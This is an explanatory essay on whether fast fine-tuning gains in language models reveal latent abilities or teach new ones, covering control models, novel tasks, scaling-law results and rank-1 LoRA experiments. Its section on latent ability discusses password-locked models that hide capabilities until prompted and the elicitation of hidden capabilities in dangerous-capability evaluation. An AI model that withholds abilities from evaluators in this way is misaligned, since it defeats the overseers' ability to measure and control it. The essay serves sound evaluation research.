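# Control models and novel tasks for interpreting fast fine-tuning gains in language models

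## What a fast fine-tuning gain can and cannot show

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, its developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by training it on a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) defines it as updating the weights of a pretrained model by training on a supervised dataset for the desired task, which usually means a file of questions paired with correct answers. In every case that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the compute of the original training.

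To see how fast a model improves, evaluators draw a learning curve. They train copies of the model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, test each copy on held-out items (questions of the same kind that do not appear in the training file), and plot the score against the number of examples. A model with high sample efficiency needs few examples to reach a given performance, so its curve climbs early. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, put a number on this by fixing a target score $\tau$ and taking the smallest training set that reaches it:

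$$N(\tau) = \inf\{n : \mathrm{perf}(n) \ge \tau\}$$

Here $\mathrm{perf}(n)$ is the expected performance after training on $n$ examples, averaged over possible training sets, so a high score from one lucky training set does not count. They call $N(\tau)$ sample complexity, though "examples to criterion" is a plainer name.

The number of fine-tuning examples needed depends on both the model and the task. The same model may need 50 examples for one task and 5,000 for another. Some of that difference comes from what the model learned about each task in pretraining. But the number also depends on the model's general learning speed (how quickly it learns tasks it has no specific prior knowledge of), and a learning curve does not separate the effects of prior knowledge and general learning speed.

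### Latent ability, elicitation and teaching

Suppose a model scores near zero on some kind of chemistry question and, after a little fine-tuning, scores near the top. The model may already have had the ability but not shown it under the prompts the evaluator tried. In that case the ability was latent, and the fine-tuning was elicitation, as a better prompt would have been. Or the model may have lacked the ability and gained it from the training data, which is teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both cases can start from the same zero-shot score, the score a model gets without being shown examples. Accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate the two cases afterwards either, since accuracy and loss can improve with more data in both.

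*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. The paper's example is translating single words from French to English. If the model succeeds when the prompt asks it to imitate a professional translator, it possesses the capability. If it succeeds only when the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, its success does not show that it possesses the capability, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

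Under this definition, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might work. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. Latent ability, in the sense used above, includes them. But this wider sense brings back the dictionary problem, because a training file can also be a dictionary. Five thousand word pairs in the fine-tuning data supply the capability about as surely as five thousand pairs in the prompt.

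Other accounts of ability also have to settle how much help is too much. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they spend much of the paper making "tried" precise. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider the behaviors a model can practically produce under finite budgets of sampling and search. They call it elicitation when post-training makes those behaviors more probable and creation when it adds to the set. On this account, an evaluator should sample many times before declaring that the model failed, because a correct answer missing from one attempt may appear in a hundred. Li and Liu accept the awkward consequence that the boundary moves with the budget. The difference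 between elicitation and teaching is probably a matter of degree, but it is still useful because twenty word pairs provide far less help than a whole dictionary.

### The common inference

The usual argument from a fast gain to a latent ability has four steps:

1. The target model, the one under evaluation, failed the target task when prompted.
2. After fine-tuning on a few examples, it succeeded on held-out items.
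3. A few examples cannot teach this task.
4. So the ability was latent.

For years, papers have treated a fast fine-tuning gain as a sign that the model already had the ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the Codex models for writing programs, counts a model as capable of a task if it performs the task after fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used. It adds that the technique should harness latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities", which assumes an answer to the question of whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says the "most natural explanation" for strong reasoning after fine-tuning on just 1,000 samples is that the ability was already in the pretrained weights.

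According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly selects the format in which it answers. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) identify the argument from small training sets as one of three that researchers give for the hypothesis. They also try to make it precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task. Under their definition, a model contains information about a task to the extent that access to its weights makes that program shorter. In their experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes adapted pretrained models to perform strongly on some tasks.

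That figure does not show whether the target ability was latent. A novel task written in English would also be complex without the model and much simpler with it, because the model already handles English. The program gets shorter because of both the model's specific knowledge of the task and the general knowledge and abilities it brings to any task, and the figure does not separate the two.

Step three is the weakest part of the argument, though it is not always wrong. If a model trains on twenty French-English word pairs and then correctly translates hundreds of unrelated words, the twenty pairs cannot have taught it those words. Vocabulary is mostly arbitrary, so learning that "chien" means "dog" doesn't help with "livre". A made-up cipher might instead reverse each word and shift every letter by three places. Twenty examples would contain the whole rule, and a good enough learner could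 find it without having seen the cipher before. Most tasks that interest evaluators, such as mathematics or programming, fall between vocabulary and ciphers.

A slow learner could not learn even the cipher from twenty examples. Step three therefore assumes both that the examples contain too little to teach the task and that the model generally learns slowly enough that, without the ability, it would have needed many more examples. An evaluator who has only the target model's learning curve on the target task does not know whether either assumption is true.

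Writing the argument as odds makes the gap easier to see:

$$\frac{P(\text{latent}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{fast})}=\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{latent})}{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(\text{latent})}{P(\text{absent})}$$

As an invented example, suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a latent ability, and a model with the ability would improve quickly 90% of the time. If a model without it would improve that fast only 5% of the time, observing a fast gain raises the probability of a latent ability from 50% to about 95%. If a model without it would do so 60% of the time, the same observation raises the probability only to 60%, which hardly justifies running the experiment.

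There is decent evidence for the 90% probability that a latent ability emerges quickly. Greenblatt and colleagues, for instance, hid abilities behind passwords and often recovered most of the performance with a handful of demonstrations. But this does not imply that every ability that emerges quickly was latent. *Bits That Count* directly compares elicitation with teaching and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information. That suggests the probability of a model learning a new ability quickly is often small, but it does not establish how small for a new model on a new task.

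### Other causes of a fast gain

General learning speed is the first rival explanation, and it becomes a more serious one as models improve. Larger models may learn faster in general; Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that only the larger of their models learned rare, complex tasks inserted into pretraining. Donoway and colleagues give a simple account of how one example can have such a large effect. If a learner has $m$ candidate rules and an example fits exactly one of them, that example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty about the rule. With 1,024 candidates, that is 10 bits, even if the label is just yes or no. They interpret this as elicitation, in which the example picks out a competence the model already has. But the account fits a fast general learner equally well, because a model with many simple rules and some ability to combine them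 will have a suitable candidate for many tasks that are new to it.

A gain can also come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues describe tasks on which a model must write "The answer is X" instead of just "X", and the early improvement comes mostly from learning that wording. If the model was already giving right answers in a form that the scoring program rejected, it had the ability, and the evaluator could have found this out by reading the answers. But a model can also gain without any ability at the task. Suppose it at first writes rambling paragraphs on a four-option test and scores zero. Once it learns to output a single letter, guessing alone brings it to 25%. Similarly, if 60% of the correct answers in a yes-or-no dataset are "no", learning to always say "no" brings it to 60%.

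Transfer from related skills can also produce a fast gain. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an experiment on instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of request at once. The researchers took 62 datasets, removed one type of task (such as translation), and trained the model on the rest. The model still improved on the missing type. A model that writes good Python may similarly pick up an obscure programming language from a few samples because the two languages require mostly the same skills. Whether to call that a latent ability in the obscure language is partly a choice of words, but reporting it as prior knowledge of the language is a factual mistake.

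Finally, the task may just be easy. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks with training sets from 50 to 5,000 examples. Accuracy rose with only 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved until the training set was much larger, and then jumped. Zero-shot accuracy did not reliably predict which tasks would need few examples, so models that fail when prompted but succeed after a little fine-tuning may have started from quite different points.

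Je and Raffel found that the best predictor of learning speed was whether training examples pulled the model's weights in similar directions, measured on examples where the model had low confidence (rank correlation 0.675). This fits the idea that some tasks are regular enough to learn from a small sample, but it is not clear evidence that those tasks are easy. All 30 tasks came from public sources, and pretraining may have prepared the model better for some than for others, so latent ability could account for part of the spread in speed.

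### Why an evaluator should care

The source of an ability may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous. If a hundred fine-tuning examples are enough to produce the ability, anyone with the weights and a hundred examples can have it. An evaluator should report this whatever the results of the controls.

But far more people can prompt a model than can fine-tune it, and a latent ability may respond to a prompt that nobody has found yet. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have elicited latent capabilities from models in many cases, sometimes long after release. Unlike elicitation, teaching requires examples that contain the ability, so someone who has it must produce them. Donoway and colleagues argue that eliciting a latent ability may take so little data and compute that actors with limited resources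 could do it, while the barrier to teaching is higher and more predictable.

The remedy also depends on the cause of the fast gain. If the ability came from particular material in the pretraining data, a developer can try removing that material from the next model's training data. If the model simply learns fast, removing the material will do little, and the evaluator has reason to worry about tasks that nobody thought to test.

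### Two controls

The first control tests the premise about the data. The evaluator fine-tunes one or more control models that differ from the target model in size or pretraining, using exactly the same examples. If a control model that almost certainly lacks the ability improves about as fast, then the examples can teach the task, the task is easy, or a model can raise its score by learning the format, and step three fails. If the control models stay near zero, those explanations become much less likely. But if the control models are smaller, the target model may still just be a faster learner in general, since a small model may be slow at everything. A filtered twin addresses this problem because it has the target model's architecture and training recipe, but its developers pretrained it without the material relevant to the target task.

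The second control tests the premise about the model. The evaluator fine-tunes the same model on novel tasks, which are synthetic tasks whose essential content did not exist when pretraining ended or which the developers kept out of the pretraining data. The model has no specific prior knowledge of these tasks, so the number of examples it needs to reach criterion measures its general learning speed. If it learns them as fast as it learned the target task, the fast gain is no evidence of a latent ability. If it needs fifty times as many examples, it probably had the target ability or a closely related skill before fine-tuning. This comparison works only if the novel tasks match the target task in difficulty and answer format. If they are too hard, the model will learn them slowly for that reason, and the evaluator may wrongly infer a latent ability.

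## Why larger models may also learn unfamiliar tasks faster

If large models learn everything quickly, a fast gain in a large model is weaker evidence of a latent ability. Several results suggest that larger models learn faster, but most come from pretraining or from training on subjects the models already partly knew. There is little direct evidence about fine-tuning on novel tasks, and the closest study found almost no effect of size.

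### Early results from pretraining and transfer

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on web text. Each network started from scratch, so none had any prior knowledge. The researchers scored them by cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Larger networks reached the same loss in fewer training steps and with fewer tokens. One formula fits the results, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens:

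$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The constants are roughly $\alpha_N=0.076$, $\alpha_D=0.095$, $N_c=8.8\times10^{13}$ and $D_c=5.4\times10^{13}$. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows.

With these constants, a model of 100 million parameters needs about 1.1 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.0, and a model ten times larger needs about 560 million. To reach 2.9, they need about 3.2 billion and 840 million. The smaller model cannot get below about 2.83 on any amount of data. So the larger model's advantage depends on which target loss the evaluator picks. It is about a factor of two at 3.0, about a factor of four at 2.9, and has no finite value at losses only the larger model can reach.

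Under the same formula, model size has very little effect when data is scarce. On 22 million tokens, the smallest dataset in the study, the second term is so large that the losses of these two models differ by less than 1%. Fine-tuning on a few examples is an extreme case of scarce data. If large pretrained models have an advantage there, it probably comes from what they learned in pretraining rather than from size alone.

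Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested something close to this. They trained some models on Python code from scratch, and others first on English text and then on the same Python. When the amount of Python was small and fixed, making the from-scratch models larger did not help them at all, but the pretrained models kept improving with size. To put a number on the benefit of pretraining, the researchers estimated how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the pretrained one. They call this the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and fit it with

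$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning. For a model of 40 million parameters that trained on 300,000 characters of Python, $D_T$ was about 1,000 times as large as $D_F$. The exponents were $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$. At those values, a model ten times larger gains about as much as one that gets a hundred times more fine-tuning data.

This effect is big, but it may come from the larger models' specific prior knowledge rather than from a higher general learning speed. English text is related to Python, and the text corpus contained small amounts of Python. An evaluator who attributed the effect to general learning speed would distrust most fast gains in large models.

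The two influences appear to be separable. When the researchers pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, $k$ rose about tenfold, while $\beta$ stayed at 0.38. Related pretraining gave the models a larger head start, but it grew with model size at the same rate as before. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesize that $\beta$ measures how well the architecture generalizes on the target material. This is still a guess, because they tried only one target language and two pretraining mixtures.

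"Scaling Laws for Transfer" also found that pretraining can do harm. When there was plenty of Python data to train on, the smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The paper calls this ossification and suggests that pretraining left the weights in a state that the model had trouble recovering from. A control model of any size may therefore learn slowly because of its pretraining.

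A year later, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger language models memorized their training data faster in every setting they tried. Larger models also memorized more of the data before they began to overfit, and forgot less during training. Memorizing an example is different from learning the rule behind it, so this result applies most directly to tasks with few rules to learn, such as vocabulary. It may still matter for other tasks if a model has to remember several examples before it can work out what they share.

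### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

More recent comparisons of model sizes come from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program grades them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on 500 held-out problems and defined test loss as the share of problems each model got wrong.

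On logarithmic scales, the loss fell along a nearly straight line as the training data grew. The slope of that line is a measure of learning speed, and the researchers fit it with

$$k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

For the base models (those without instruction tuning), one of their fits gives $K_{\max}=0.135$ and $N_0=11.5$ billion parameters. At those values, doubling the training data cuts the error rate by about 0.4% of its current value in the 0.5B model, 3.5% in the 7B, 6.6% in the 32B and 7.8% in the 72B. Most of this increase with model size occurs below 32B.

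Models of similar size also learned at different speeds. The fits for the instruction-tuned versions imply that doubling the data cuts the error by about 7.2% in the 72B Qwen model and 5.2% in the 70B Llama 3 model. The training procedure was the same, so the difference must come from the models' architecture or earlier training.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit a second curve that separates how much a model can gain from how quickly it gets there. These are their estimates for the base models, from the first 30% of training steps:

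| Model size | Largest possible gain (percentage points) | Problems needed for half of that gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3B | 7.3 | 5,110 |
| 7B | 18.8 | 3,726 |
| 14B | 25.2 | 4,555 |
| 32B | 32.8 | 3,576 |
| 72B | 30.8 | 5,862 |

The larger models mostly had more to gain, but the number of problems a model needed to reach half of its own potential gain did not fall steadily with size, and the 72B model needed the most. An evaluator who counts the problems needed to reach a fixed score would still find the large models faster, partly because they start higher and can improve more.

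Neither measure shows how fast these models learn something new. Mathematics is familiar to all of them, and the larger ones may have improved faster because they already knew more of it. The number of problems is also a loose measure of how much data they needed. When the researchers replaced the full training set with a smaller one and repeated it up to 25 times, final performance did not get significantly worse. Much of the apparent benefit of more problems therefore seems to have come from the extra training steps.

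### Novel tasks injected into pretraining

Novel tasks let researchers measure the effect of model size separately from that of prior knowledge. Researchers also need to control how often each model sees these tasks, because the effect of size may depend on frequency. *From Data to Knowledge (2025)*, which measures how efficiently language models learn facts from a text corpus, reports that models of different sizes differed little on facts that appear often, but larger models were more sample-efficient on rare facts.

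Huang and colleagues controlled both novelty and frequency. They pretrained five models from the open OLMo family, with nominal sizes of 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus. The models differed mainly in width, the number of units in each layer. The researchers inserted short items from two invented tasks into the training text.

Both tasks use 100 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each item contains two of these tokens and a label. In the comparison task, the label is one of two other random tokens, which indicate whether the first value is smaller than the second. One item is "address analyze pony", where "pony" means true. In the modular-addition task, the label is the token whose value is the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. If "address" had the value 37 and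 "analyze" had 81, the label would be the token for 18.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of them and were tested on the rest. To pass the test, a model has to work out the hidden values, or at least their order, from how the tokens behave in the training pairs, because memorizing those pairs doesn't give it the answers to new ones.

The frequency of the inserted items ranged from $7.8\times10^{-3}$ to $2.4\times10^{-8}$, or from roughly 1,000 items per batch to one item every ten batches. (A batch is the set of text sequences the model processes before each weight update.) Pretraining lasted about 50,000 batches, so the lowest frequency gave about 5,000 items, and each training pair appeared once on average. At one item per batch, each pair appeared about ten times.

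Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller models failed, and they also succeeded on held-out pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, a delayed and often sudden move from memorizing the training items to solving new ones. In a model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues also found a single direction in the internal activity that encoded the order of the tokens. Replacing a token's position along that direction with another token's changed the model's answer accordingly 96% of the time, so the model was using the order it had learned.

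The result most relevant to general learning speed comes from the middle of the frequency range, between $2.4\times10^{-6}$ and $2.4\times10^{-5}$. At these frequencies, models of every size had about the same loss on the inserted task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text. Larger models reached that point sooner, so they needed fewer items. The researchers write that size in this range "only improves sample efficiency". But at $2.4\times10^{-7}$, which is one item per batch, the smaller models followed the larger ones for a while and then stopped improving, one size after another.

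Their main claim is about those plateaus. They distinguish a small model that would catch up with more data from one that would never reach the large model's loss, even with unlimited data. Only the first case concerns sample efficiency. They say explicitly that their argument differs from the claim that larger models are more sample-efficient, and that the two explanations are complementary. An evaluator should not cite the plateaus as a measurement of how much faster large models learn.

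### How width protects a rare task

Huang and colleagues explain the plateaus with a simpler system, a network that learns a mixture of 32 numerical prediction tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, which are patterns in the input that help predict the answer. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the strength of the feature within that task:

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

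Here $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ appears, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much its $j$-th feature contributes to the answer. The paper proves that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and each has a main feature of strength 1 and a minor feature of strength 0.25. The common task's features have utilities of 0.9 and 0.225, and the rare task's have 0.1 and 0.025. A network of width two keeps both of the common task's features and neither of the rare task's. A network of width three also keeps the rare task's main feature. The narrower network could have represented that feature, but the common task's minor feature reduces its average error more.

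Ranking alone does not explain how a wide network learns something it seldom sees. The next step in the argument concerns gradients, which determine the direction and size of each change to the weights. A task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. For the common tasks taken together, the gradient $G_F$ obeys

$$\lVert G_F\rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F}$$

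where $\delta_F$ is the part of the common tasks that the network has not yet captured, and $\lambda_1$ is the weight of their most important feature. As $\delta_F$ approaches zero, so does the gradient. A wide network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they hardly disturb its weights. A narrow network never gets that far, so the common tasks keep pulling on weights that the rare task also needs.

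The narrow network then falls into what the researchers call an update-and-forget loop. A rare example moves the weights a little toward the rare task, and the many common examples that follow move them back. By the time the next rare example arrives, the network has lost most of what it learned from the last one. In the smallest case, where two tasks compete for a single unit, the unit's alignment with the rare task shrinks to about $e^{-2\eta G}$ of its earlier value over $G$ common updates with step size $\eta$. With a step size of 0.01, 37% of the alignment survives a gap of 50 updates, and less than 0.01% survives a gap of 500.

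If forgetting is the problem, the gap between rare examples should matter even when their total number stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for a number of steps and then supplying the missed examples in one batch. In the simple networks, longer gaps reduced performance on the rare task at every width, but far more steeply in narrow networks. They repeated the test in OLMo pretraining by inserting 1 comparison item in every batch, 10 items every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 items every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, while long gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task. This is good evidence that forgetting is the problem, because if only the total number of examples mattered, the models would do equally well in every condition.

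They then measured the interference directly. At each step of an OLMo run, they computed the direction in which the weights should move to improve on the comparison task, then measured its cosine similarity to the actual update. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They included only the first-layer units that mattered most for the task. When a batch contained task items, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model.

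In the 20M model, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, whether or not the batch contained task items. The part of the update that came from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the task direction, compared with 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. Ordinary text therefore barely moved the larger model's weights along the task direction. In the 20M model, the positive similarity means that ordinary text moved the weights toward the task on average, so the large swings around that average are better evidence of interference than the average itself.

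Some other explanations of why size helps bear more directly on speed. Huang and colleagues discuss earlier work by Edelman and colleagues, who showed that a wider network is more likely to begin training with some units that already line up with a task's features. Such a network needs fewer examples to learn tasks that involve many features. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another explanation, from a team at MIT, which ties the benefits of scale to superposition, the way a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. These explanations are compatible, and accepting the OLMo results doesn't require choosing between them.

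The OLMo experiments cover only two tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test models above 4B parameters or models trained for unusually long. All five sizes also used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

The biggest limitation for an evaluator is that the models learned these tasks during pretraining. Fine-tuning on a single task puts that task in every batch and removes the common tasks that would overwrite it. The model should then forget much less of what it learns from each update, and a small model could do well. Huang and colleagues assume that later training can teach a small model tasks it failed to learn in pretraining.

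These findings imply that large models have an indirect advantage in fine-tuning. A large model finishes pretraining with more rare skills than a small one, and these may include the target ability or related skills that make the target task easier to learn. So a larger model is more likely to have the target ability in latent form, and more likely to improve quickly even if it lacks that ability.

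### Fine-tuning on invented languages

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, come much closer to the evaluator's situation. They fine-tuned 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact grammar. In one of these languages, the lowest rules produce short runs of digits, such as "3 1" or "1 2 3", and the higher rules put these runs in order. No model could know the grammar beforehand, and the strings have no meaning that might help.

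The researchers trained each model on 1 to 1,024 strings for up to 50 passes and kept the best result. They then tested whether it could tell unseen valid strings from invalid ones a single edit away. The score is the chance that the model rates a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

All the models scored above 0.99 when given enough strings, such as 512. The model families' average scores across five training-set sizes, from 1 to 1,024, were between 0.88 and 0.93. The largest model was the best in only a few families. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that size improved performance when the models learned from strings in the prompt, but not when they learned by fine-tuning. Even with prompting, the benefit was irregular, and the 7B Mistral model did better than the 12B one. Evaluators should not use how well a model learns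 from prompts to estimate how fast it learns by fine-tuning.

This result is a counterexample to the idea that larger models learn every new task faster. It doesn't establish a general rule, though, because the test could have shown only a small difference.

The scores were close to their ceiling with a few hundred training strings, and an average over training sets of 1, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 strings could hide the difference between a model that needed 100 strings and one that needed 200. Each string also carries more information than an item in the comparison task, which has a single true-or-false label. One sample string involved 23 choices between alternative rules, in a grammar with about 20 rules.

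Ghosh and colleagues did not search extensively for the best learning rate or batch size, and they acknowledge that other kinds of formal language need further study. They expect fine-tuning to improve with size in models above 13B, although they found no such trend in smaller models.

Differences between model families may matter as much as differences in size. The Llama-3 models had the lowest average, behind the older Llama-2 models. They also reached their best score later, after a median of 37 passes through the data, compared with 7.5 for Llama-2. Possible reasons include ossification and a poorly suited learning rate.

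Together, the Python experiments and the formal-language result suggest that larger models fine-tune faster mainly when pretraining has taught them something useful for the task. If so, a large model that learns much faster than a small one probably already had relevant knowledge, though that might be a related skill rather than the target ability. The OLMo results are some evidence against this reading, since larger models needed fewer examples to learn entirely new tasks.

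These estimates of the effect of size vary widely. Suppose an evaluator compares a target model with a control model a tenth of its size and wants to correct for the difference. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a factor of two or four for the losses worked out above, the exchange rate from Hernandez and colleagues gives about a hundred, and the results on formal languages give roughly one. A target model that learned ten times faster than its control would look unusually fast under some of these corrections and slow under another, so the evaluator has to measure both models' general learning speed directly.

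## Smaller models fine-tuned on the same data

The easiest control model to find is a smaller model from the target model's family. Developers often release a family in several sizes, which usually share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and much of their training recipe, so an evaluator can vary size while holding much else fixed. But a small model can fail to improve for reasons unrelated to the target ability, and most of the work in using this control is ruling those reasons out.

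### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same examples and scores it on the same held-out items, with the same prompt and grading program. Two or three smaller models of different sizes are better than one, because a single control model may be unusual. All the models, including the large one, should come from one family if possible. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Qwen2.5 models generally matched Llama 3 models while updating about a tenth as many parameters, so comparing a large Qwen with a small Llama would mix the effect of size with the effect of family.

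Training settings should be tuned separately for each model size, because a learning rate (which scales each weight update) that suits a 32B model may be wrong for a 1.5B one. The evaluator should try several learning rates and numbers of epochs (passes through the training data) for each size, with the same number of trials for each, and choose the settings that perform best on validation problems separate from the held-out items.

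Two of the most useful published comparisons did not do this. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same settings for every model from 0.5B to 14B. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained all the weights of its smaller models, but for the largest ones it trained only small added matrices, at ten times the learning rate. The number of epochs also matters, because a run that stops too soon can look like a failure to generalize. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes models whose scores outside the training subject dipped early in training and later recovered.

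Repeated runs matter most when the training set is tiny. With 29 examples, one unusually helpful example could change the result, so the evaluator should draw several sets of 29 from a larger pool and train on each with several random seeds. The test also adds noise. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, has 30 problems. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, its score from one attempt per problem has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

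Finally, the evaluator should compare whole learning curves. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long working, called a reasoning trace or long chain of thought, before answering. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 220,000 traces, and each model's score was its average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

After 8,000 traces, every model scored lower than before fine-tuning. Even the 14B Qwen2.5 model fell from 50% to 45%. The 14B model had clearly passed its starting score by 16,000 traces, while the 1.5B model needed 32,000 to pass its own, and then only slightly. The 0.5B model never recovered. It started at 14% and scored 11% after 220,000 traces. Someone who tested the models only at 8,000 traces would therefore have concluded that the data helped none of them, and someone who tested only at 16,000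 that it helped the 14B model but not the 1.5B.

### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, listed at NeurIPS 2025, applies this control by fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 traces from DeepSeek R1. The 32B model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5B and 7B models had small or negative gains, even though their validation loss improved.

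That last detail shows that the small models did learn something, because they got better at predicting the next token of an unseen trace when given the correct text up to that point. But on a test, a model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and the training helped little with that. This is also a reason to choose training settings by accuracy on validation problems instead of by validation loss.

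Large gains from small training sets are not unusual in models trained to reason. *LIMO* (2025) reports a rise from 45.3% to 66.8% on a set of olympiad problems after fine-tuning on 817 carefully chosen examples. The 29-trace result is harder to reconcile with the curves from Luo and colleagues, whose 14B model got worse after 8,000 traces. Model size may matter a great deal between 14B and 32B, or the difference may come from the choice of traces or the training settings. The possible effect of training settings is another reason to tune them for each model.

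### The rank-1 LoRA arm

A large model might also improve more just because fine-tuning can adjust more weights. To test this, the researchers trained the 32B model again with a rank-1 LoRA.

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the model's original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, then $A$ is $N \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times M$, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 1, $A$ is a single column and $B$ a single row. A $5{,}000 \times 5{,}000$ matrix has 25 million weights, but its rank-1 correction has only 10,000 trainable numbers. The correction can respond to only one pattern in the matrix's input and shift the output along only one direction.

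In the 29-trace study, the adapter (the set of all these corrections) had 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model, and the 32B model still improved substantially. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, give scores for a similar adapter on the same model. They trained it for five epochs on 1,000 R1 traces and compared it with full fine-tuning:

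| Test | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapter had roughly 10 million trainable parameters, or 0.03% of the large model's 32 billion, and recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of a 1.5B model adjusts about 150 times as many parameters, so the number of trainable parameters is a poor explanation of why the large model improved and the small ones did not.

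The adapter still works inside a frozen network of 32 billion parameters, which may give it far more to build on. Its 10 million trainable numbers are also not a tight limit for so little data. The 1,000 traces that Ward and colleagues used contained about 10 million tokens. If the 29 traces were of similar length, they contained about 290,000 tokens, so the adapter had more than 30 trainable numbers per token. An adapter of that size could plausibly store new information from the traces as well as bring out existing abilities.

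A much tighter limit would be better evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That could store very little new mathematics, although it may be enough for an answer format.

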